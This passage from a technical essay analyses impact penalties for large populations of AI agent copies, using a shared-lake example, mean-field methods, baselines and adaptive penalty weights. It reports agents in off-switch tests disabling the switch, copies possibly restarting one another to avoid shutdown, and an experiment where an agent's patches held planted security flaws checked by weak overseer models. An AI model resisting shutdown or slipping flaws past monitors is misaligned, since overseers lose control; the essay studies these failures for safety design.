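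All these measures concern what the agents themselves could still achieve, and the people around them may have different abilities and goals. The computer scientist Sheila McIlraith and her co-authors put other people's prospects into the reward. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add the following amount when the agent finishes its task in state s′:

α Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

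Each V is a possible value function of someone who will act later, P(V) is its probability, and the "caring coefficient" α sets how much the agent cares. This formula rewards help and discourages harm. To discourage only harm, the researchers replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

They tested the approach in a grid world where two agents each needed the same key to build a box. An agent that leaves with the key can still do anything the key allows, so a measure of its own abilities might find nothing wrong. The other agent, however, can't finish its task. In a version where both agents moved at once and the second followed a fixed policy, the results were:

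| Caring coefficient, α | Caring agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so even slight concern for others is enough to make it return the key. With α above 1, the caring agent waits for the second agent to use the key first. This policy would probably fail if both agents adopted it, since each would wait for the other and neither would build a box. The experiment couldn't show this, because only one agent was learning to be considerate.

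The lake has the same problem. If a considerate copy assumes that the others won't use the hook, it expects its own hook to cost the fishermen nothing, and so do the other nineteen. The penalty therefore has to include the people affected and also universal adoption:

P_others(π) = Σ_V P(V) · E[max(V(s_∅) − V(s_π), 0)]

If the fishermen's value function is 10 when the fish survive and 0 when they don't, the penalty for twenty users is again 10. The choice of value function matters more in the tour-boat case. The operators' profits don't depend on the fish, so a universalized penalty based only on those profits would be zero.

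The designer must also choose how to combine the value functions. In another example from Alamdari and colleagues, an agent plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for others to find. If the agent maximizes their average value, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it considers only the person who would be worst off, it leaves the doll where the farthest person's walk is as short as possible. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one person's walk longer.

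Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for obtaining realistic value functions, and that different people's utilities may be on different scales. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates an alternative, which is to count the tasks others could still start. For the lake, the developer could ask how many of the people who fish there could still do so next year. This needs no estimate of how much each person enjoys fishing, but it is crude, because everyone could still start fishing in a lake with only a tenth of its fish left.

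The list of those affected can also include natural processes such as streams, as in McIlraith's *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), so a developer could give the fish population its own value function. The talk also covers effects on what people know. If an agent changes someone's password without telling them, the account still exists but its owner can't use it. A penalty that assumed people knew everything about the new state would miss this loss.

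### The penalty for a large population

With thousands of copies, the developer can calculate attainable utility for the distribution of the population. An ordinary Q function gives the value of one agent's action, which barely changes a large population. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* defines a Q function for what the whole population does:

Q(μ, h) = r(μ, h) + γ sup_h′ Q(Φ(μ, h), h′)

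As before, μ is the distribution of states, h gives the action probabilities, r is the average reward and Φ is the mean-field update. After this step, the population follows the best common policy.

To build the penalty, the developer replaces the task reward with the reward for auxiliary goal i and calculates a function Qᵢ for each goal. The penalty for one step is

P(μ, π) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(μ, h_π) − Qᵢ(μ, h_∅)|

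where h_π is what policy π tells the copies to do at μ, and h_∅ has every copy do nothing.

In the shared service example, half the copies are waiting. The auxiliary goal is to keep the queue short, with a reward of −1 per step for each waiting copy and a discount factor of 0.9.

| What every waiting copy does in this step | Share waiting afterwards | Q | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | −1.538 | – |
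| Sends a request | 0.500 | −1.538 | 0 |
| Sends a request with probability ½ | 0.375 | −1.153 | 0.385 |

The eager policy leaves the queue unchanged, so its zero penalty is correct. But the policy that shortens the queue gets a penalty of 0.385, all of which comes from that improvement.

The calculation takes a lot of computation because each auxiliary goal needs its own Q function over distributions. The SafeLife result gives some hope that one goal might be enough, but that experiment had only one agent. Errors in the mean-field approximation also carry over to the penalty. For twenty copies that each use the hook with probability 0.2, the penalty is 0 when it should be 1.96.

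### When the copies do good together

Universalizing an absolute-value penalty makes it penalize good actions more. Suppose the fish in a lake will die unless at least fifteen of the twenty copies each release some young fish. One copy's contribution changes nothing, so the single-agent penalty for helping is zero. If all twenty help, the auxiliary goal rises from 0 to 10, so the universalized penalty is 10, the same as for destroying a healthy lake.

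The obvious solution is to count only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does this for one agent. It compares the Q-value of acting with that of doing nothing, and penalizes only negative effects. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing every difference can hinder desirable change more than penalizing only losses does.

Turner and colleagues chose absolute changes because they wanted people to be able to correct the agent. Once switched off, an agent can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals. Preventing the shutdown therefore raises its attainable utilities, so a penalty on losses alone is zero. In their off-switch test, the agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same with a baseline in which the agent never acts. With either penalty, the agent left the switch alone when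 all changes counted, but disabled it when only losses did.

A group of copies could avoid shutdown in ways that one copy can't, for instance by restarting one another. A universalized penalty therefore has to treat three cases differently:

| Result of universal adoption | Change in attainable utility | Absolute penalty | Penalty on losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fish die instead of surviving | 10 → 0 | 10 | 10 |
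| The fish survive instead of dying | 0 → 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The copies stay on instead of shutting down | 0 → 10 | 10 | 0 |

Neither column is right in all three rows. A developer could use both, penalizing only losses in what other people can achieve, but penalizing every change in the copies' own power. The first part would cover the fish, and the second would cover staying switched on, keeping passwords and controlling computing resources. This split works only if the two parts don't overlap. If the copies' own goals include catching fish, restocking the lake also increases their power and is penalized again.

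Even when it counts only losses, relative reachability has a problem because it gives every state the same weight. In the shared service, the queue can shrink but never grow. Suppose the developer tracks five possible shares of waiting copies: ½, ⅜, ¼, ⅛ and nearly zero. All five are reachable while half the copies are waiting. Once the restrained policy has cut the share to ⅜, the population can't return to ½, so it has lost one state in five. The penalty is 0.2, although nobody wants the longer queue back. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. A weight of zero on the longer queue would remove the penalty, but the developer would then have to say which states are worth keeping, and impact penalties were supposed to make that unnecessary.

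## What a universalized penalty would forbid

Whether a universalized penalty forbids the hook depends first on the baseline. A developer could compare the policy with every copy being idle, with one hook user being idle while the others follow the policy, or with how the copies use the lake now. The table shows the change in total utility for each comparison. As before, each copy that uses the hook gains 1, and all twenty copies lose 10 if more than five use it.

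| Policy | Every copy idle | One user idle | Now: three use it | Now: all twenty use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five use the hook | +5 | +1 | +2 | +185 |
| Six use it | −194 | −199 | −197 | −14 |
| All twenty use it | −180 | +1 | −183 | 0 |

If the baseline assumes that only one user stops, use by all twenty looks harmless, because the other nineteen would kill the fish anyway. Use by six looks worst, because any one of them could save the lake by stopping. Training against this baseline would push a policy away from six users, but as easily toward twenty as toward five.

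Comparing with current behavior only shows whether an update makes things worse. If all twenty copies already use the hook, an update that changes nothing passes. Small harms can also build up. If each release lowers total utility by 3 and the developer tolerates a loss of 4 per release, ten releases can all pass while lowering it by 30. The developer can avoid this by comparing every release with the world before the first one.

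The all-idle baseline shows the whole effect of the policy, but it is an odd world to simulate. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if their AI failed to switch on, people would probably just try again. If 10,000 copies went idle at once, their users would move to another company's agents. If those agents would also use the hook, the fish die in the baseline too, and the penalty is zero. That forecast may be accurate, but if every company reasons this way, none of them ever counts the damage to the lake as its own doing. Assuming that outsiders keep behaving as they do now avoids this problem but makes the baseline less realistic.

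Idleness can also be dangerous. If the copies run the pumps that keep the lake's water fit for fish, the fish die when every copy is idle, and no policy can do worse than that. The baseline then has to be a simple, safe policy that keeps the pumps running.

### Old faults in a larger group

Krakovna and colleagues describe two bad incentives that come from the choice of baseline. The first is interference. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer eats it, because the starting state can't be reached once the sushi is eaten. A population of copies would have the same incentive. Fishermen lower a lake's fish stock a little every day, so copies penalized for any departure from the original stock gain by keeping the fishermen away. The interference probably gets worse with more copies, since one might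 obstruct a single boat but twenty could close the lake to fishing.

The second is offsetting, which comes from comparing the world with one where the agent never acted. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have broken it. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for the difference until it puts the vase back on the belt. A universalized penalty has the same fault if it compares a whole run of the policy with a whole run of inaction. Copies rewarded for restocking a dying lake could collect the reward and then take the fish out again to avoid the penalty. A rule against undoing one's own work wouldn't prevent this, since one copy could restock the lake and another could remove the fish. Penalizing only losses would prevent it, because saving the fish is not a loss.

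The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoids both incentives. In a population, though, simulating further inaction to catch delayed effects can hide overuse. In the GovSim example where five copies catch 51 tons in the first month and 50 in every later month, the seventh catch empties the lake. But for each of the first six months, the simulated copies stop fishing after that month's catch and the stock recovers to 100 tons, so an auxiliary goal of keeping the fish alive shows no loss, and a developer who scored only those months would see a penalty of zero.

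If the simulated copies instead carry on with their policy, the error reverses. Resting for any one of the first six months would let the lake refill and then sustain catches of 50 tons, so each of those months gets the full penalty for the collapse, which is therefore counted six times. Scoring the whole run once against a single idle run counts the collapse once, and if the penalty covers only losses, it gives the agent no reason to offset a rescue.

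It is also hard to decide whether the penalty should cover other people's reactions. *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a forum post, considers an agent that pushes a vase to one side, after which a person decides to break it. If the agent is penalized for whatever people do in response, it has a reason to control them, which the post calls clinginess. If it isn't, it can avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage. A universalized penalty partly closes this loophole, because a copy gains nothing by getting another copy to do the damage. But it can still get outsiders to do it, for instance by telling six fishermen where to buy the hook.

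### What each copy should pay

When all twenty copies use the hook, the loss of the fish costs 200 in total. If each copy pays the full 200, the charges add up to 4,000. If each pays a twentieth, they add up to 200, but the charge on each copy is only 10. At the original gain of 1 per user, either charge is enough to stop everyone. The difference appears if the hook is worth 12 to each user. Suppose the developer compares only a ban with universal use, and adds a five-permit rule for reference:

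| Rule | Total utility if each user gains 1 | Total utility if each user gains 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Each user pays the full 200 | 0 (nobody uses it) | 0 (nobody uses it) |
| Each user pays a share of 10 | 0 (nobody uses it) | 40 (everybody uses it) |
| Five copies have permits | 5 | 60 |

The full penalty can forbid a policy that does more good than harm, and this problem gets worse as the number of copies grows. If 10,000 copies each gain 1, the penalty rules out any policy whose total harm exceeds 1, even though the total gain is 10,000.

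The right penalty depends on who chooses the policy. If one developer chooses it for every copy, the 1/N share is correct, because the shares add up to the total harm. That share is too small if the copies keep learning separately. A sixth user who gains 12 and faces a penalty of only 10 will go ahead, destroying fish worth 200 and reducing total utility by 188.

The usual remedy would be to penalize each copy for the damage its own action adds, but this works badly around a threshold. With six users, the lake would survive if any one of them abstained, so each is penalized for the full damage of 200, and the penalties total 1,200. With twenty users, one abstaining would not save the lake, so nobody is penalized. The clinginess post ends with a hunch that a good solution might use something equivalent to the Shapley value, which divides a joint result by averaging what each member adds over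 every order in which they could join. Only the sixth user to join damages the lake, and each of twenty users is sixth in a twentieth of the orders, so each receives a penalty of 10. The total now matches the damage, but each penalty is the same as the equal share and deters no better.

Dividing the penalty among copies that learn separately can't replace a limit on how many may act. But a developer who sets one policy for all the copies can assign each an equal share of the penalty.

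### Whether one copy's expected effect is enough

The full charge and the zero charge resemble two mistakes described in *Universalizability Done Right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One is "rounding to zero", or ignoring a small contribution to a large harm. The other is the "total cost fallacy", which treats any contribution as if it were the whole harm. The post recommends weighing the expected costs of an action against its benefits, ideally through something like a carbon tax that builds the social cost into the price. For electricity it suggests imagining prices 50% higher and asking whether the use would still be worthwhile. (The 50% is an estimate on which two AI models agreed, so it is not worth much as a number.)

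Here, universalizing is a way to estimate the harm from one contribution. A person imagines everyone acting alike, adds up the harm and divides it by the number of contributions. *Universalizability Done Right* also says to count everyone's benefits, and to universalize the procedure that leads to an action rather than the action. Universalizing the procedure permits a career outside farming, much as asking what would happen if everyone felt free to become a dentist permits dentistry.

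The average is the correct expected effect in one simple case. If a copy thinks that any number of others from 0 to 19 is equally likely to use the hook, the expected effect of its own use is

(1/20) × [U(20) − U(0)] = −180/20 = −9

The copy should refrain, even though its use would do damage in only one of the twenty cases. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), following the philosopher Derek Parfit, likewise warns against treating a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance at all.

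The objection is that people often know more than this. Kagan (2011) describes puzzling cases where the result is bad if enough people act, yet no single act seems to change anything. Kagan and several other philosophers respond by judging each act by its expected consequences. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, argues that this response fails. A supply chain with spare stock can absorb small changes in demand. A buyer who knows that demand is far from the point where the seller would order more can therefore expect to have almost no effect, whatever the average effect of a purchase is. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, also find the argument from thresholds inadequate.

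The lake example shows this. Suppose each of the other nineteen copies independently uses the hook with probability 0.9. The chance that exactly five do is about 7 in 100 billion, so the expected damage from one more user is about 0.00000001, while the user still gains 1. The expected net effect is positive even without rounding the damage to zero, yet twenty copies that each reason this way will kill the fish.

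A defender can reply that a single copy is then right to go ahead, because its restraint would save nothing. That seems correct for one copy among strangers, but a developer chooses for all twenty. Moving them all from using the hook to a five-permit rule raises utility by 185, even if the threshold is known exactly.

The forum post distinguishes cooperators from independent agents, following the philosopher Donald Regan. A plan has to work given who will actually take part. If the developer controls ten copies and another company's ten will use the hook regardless, stopping the first ten does not save the lake and gives up a gain of 10. If only three outside copies will use it, the developer can let two of its own do so, for a total of 5. A universalized penalty would get both cases wrong if it counted the outside copies as following the same policy.

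### Five places in the lake

A ban on the hook wastes the five places the lake can support. The obvious compromise is to let every copy use the hook with the same small probability p. If the copies draw independently, the expected utility is

20p − 200 × P(more than five users)

The best value, given earlier as about 6.4%, comes from setting the chance that exactly five of the other nineteen use the hook to the break-even point of 1 in 200:

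11,628 × p⁵ × (1 − p)¹⁴ = 1/200

The number 11,628 is how many ways there are to choose five copies from nineteen. The relevant solution is p ≈ 0.064.

| Rule | Average number of users | Chance of collapse | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the hook | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each with probability 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.002% | 0.60 |
| Each with probability 0.064 | 1.3 | 0.12% | 1.04 |
| Each with probability 0.1 | 2 | 1.1% | −0.25 |
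| Each with probability 0.25 | 5 | 38% | −72 |
| A public lottery for five places | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Each copy has the same one-in-four chance of using the hook in the last two rows. The rows' results differ by 77 because the lottery never draws more than five winners, while independent copies have to leave nearly four places empty on average to guard against bad luck.

The lottery is still a single policy for all twenty copies, "use the hook if the lottery draws your number". To follow it, each copy must be able to act on a number that no other copy has and a result that all of them can see. Without the numbers, every copy would respond to a shared draw in the same way, which is how a common draw destroyed the lake earlier. If the copies had numbers but no shared result, each would have to draw for itself, and the total would be left to chance. A universalization test that removes names and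 numbers to stop agents from making exceptions for themselves would therefore rule out the best policy.

The worry about exceptions is reasonable, though. "Only copy 7 may use the hook" is harmless if every copy follows it. But if each of twenty copies proposes the rule with its own number in it, every version passes the test and all twenty copies fish. The choice of which copy may use the hook has to come from a single source that no copy controls, and the penalty has to apply to the rule for making that choice.

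A fixed list naming copies 1 to 5 would also yield a total of 5. Both rules meet Grillo's requirement that universalizing leave everyone better off than in the uncooperative equilibrium, since each copy gets −9 under universal use and even the fifteen without a place do better than that. The requirement therefore doesn't settle the choice between a list and a lottery. The lottery gives every copy an expected 0.25, an advantage that matters if the copies work for different people.

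It also has to be run well. If only ten of the twenty copies want the hook and the lottery includes all twenty, half the places go unused on average. If two companies each run a lottery for five places, there are ten users and utility is −190. A sixth permit is enough to kill the fish. If the lottery issues one permit too many with probability e, five places are worth 5 − 199e on average and four places are worth 4 + e, so the developer should leave one place empty whenever e is above 1 in 200.

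### A hard limit on collective cost

An impact penalty needs a weight that sets how much reward is worth a given amount of impact, and nobody knows the right weight in advance. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large weight, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that a million small reductions might leave the AI idle and the next one might make it dangerous.

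In the lake example, suppose the developer can choose only between a ban and universal use, and the penalty for losing the fish is 10. Universal use scores 20 − 10λ, where λ is the weight on the penalty, and the ban scores 0. A small drop in λ from just above 2 to just below it therefore changes the result from nobody using the hook to all twenty using it. If the developer can also choose the five-permit rule, which scores 5 at any weight, universal use scores highest only when λ is below 1.5.

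One alternative is to drop the weight and set a limit. The developer looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose collective cost stays within a budget. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, show how to do this for a large population. For N interchangeable agents, the problem is

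maximize V_R(π) subject to V_C(π) ≤ 0

where V_R is the expected discounted reward per agent under policy π, and V_C is the expected discounted cost per agent, measured relative to the budget.

Solving the problem for an infinite population and giving the answer to N agents can go wrong, because a policy that exactly meets the limit on average in the infinite population may exceed it in a finite one. Mondal and colleagues therefore replace the limit of 0 with a slightly stricter one. With S possible states and A possible actions per agent, the extra strictness and the resulting error in the best achievable reward are both on the order of

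(√S + √A)/√N

With four states and two actions, this is 0.34 times a constant that depends on the problem for 100 agents, and 0.034 times the same constant for 10,000. The policy found this way provably keeps the N agents within the original limit. If rewards, costs and transitions don't depend on what share of the population takes each action, the √A term disappears.

The proof assumes that N is large enough, that some policy stays below the limit by a margin, and that the discount factor meets a condition like the one in the unconstrained mean-field theorem. The error grows as that margin shrinks. This theorem doesn't cover the lake's sudden collapse either. Learning the policy from data also takes many samples. The number grows with the sixth power of the precision, so halving the error takes 64 times as many.

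A developer also has to limit the right quantity. The theorem controls an expected cost, but a rule that "at most 25% of copies use the hook on average" permits independent draws with p = 0.25, which kill the fish 38% of the time. If the developer instead caps the probability of collapse at 1 in 1,000, each of twenty independent copies may use the hook about 6% of the time. With 1,000 copies and a lake that can support 250 users, each may use it about 21% of the time, because the number of users varies less relative to the lake's capacity. A lottery that issues as many permits as the lake can support could use the full capacity at either size. In this framework, the developer would have to record the permits in the copies' starting states, since a policy can depend only on an agent's own state and the distribution of the population.

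A hard limit works well for a harm that the developer can name, but Krakovna and colleagues explain why it works badly as a general rule against side effects. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable could not make an omelette, even if people badly wanted one. Limits on the fish stock or the load on an archive avoid this problem, but they don't protect anything the developer forgot to list.

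### Adjusting the weight after each loss

The other alternative is to keep the penalty and let experience set its weight. In the method of Overman and Bayati, an agent proposes several actions, and a group of overseers scores each one and also scores a cautious baseline action. The penalty Δ is the total difference between an action's scores and the baseline's. The system takes the action with the highest value of utility minus λΔ, observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and updates the weight:

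λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the rate of loss the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a full loss raises the weight by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015, so nineteen safe actions cancel the increase from one full loss.

After T actions, the average loss is guaranteed to be at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the system always chooses the baseline action. The reason is fairly simple. Baseline actions cause no loss, so the weight can never rise much above λ̄, and if losses kept coming faster than α, it would have to. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. If λ̄ is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the limit is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. Reports of losses that arrive up to D steps late add D/T.

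Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue, and about half the time its most thorough patch contained a deliberate security flaw. Ten weaker models acted as overseers, and each saw only a few of the code files. The minimal patch was the baseline.

| Rule | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
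| Target α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always take the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at a target of 5% it solved only 2.3 percentage points more issues than the most cautious rule. It reduced performance less in a text-based adventure game with moral choices. At a target of 10%, the rate of avoidable violations was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without the penalty, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. These tests each involved a single agent, and the researchers planted the flaws in the first test themselves.

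With a population of copies, the guarantee is most likely to fail at the requirement that the baseline action cause no loss. If one copy leaves the hook alone but the other nineteen use it, the fish still die. That copy's weight then rises after every loss without preventing the next one, and the guarantee no longer holds. The requirement can hold only if one weight governs all the copies, so that the baseline is for all of them to stand back. Outsiders must also not cause the loss by themselves. The controller must update the weight only once per collective outcome. If 10,000 copies each report the same overloaded archive and the controller treats every report as a new loss, the weight rises by 10,000 times the correct amount.

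Overman and Bayati note that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It learns from losses, which is acceptable for an archive that recovers within minutes of an overload. When a lake collapses, however, the method can learn from the loss only after the fish are gone. For that kind of harm, a developer needs to set the limit before the first copy uses the hook.
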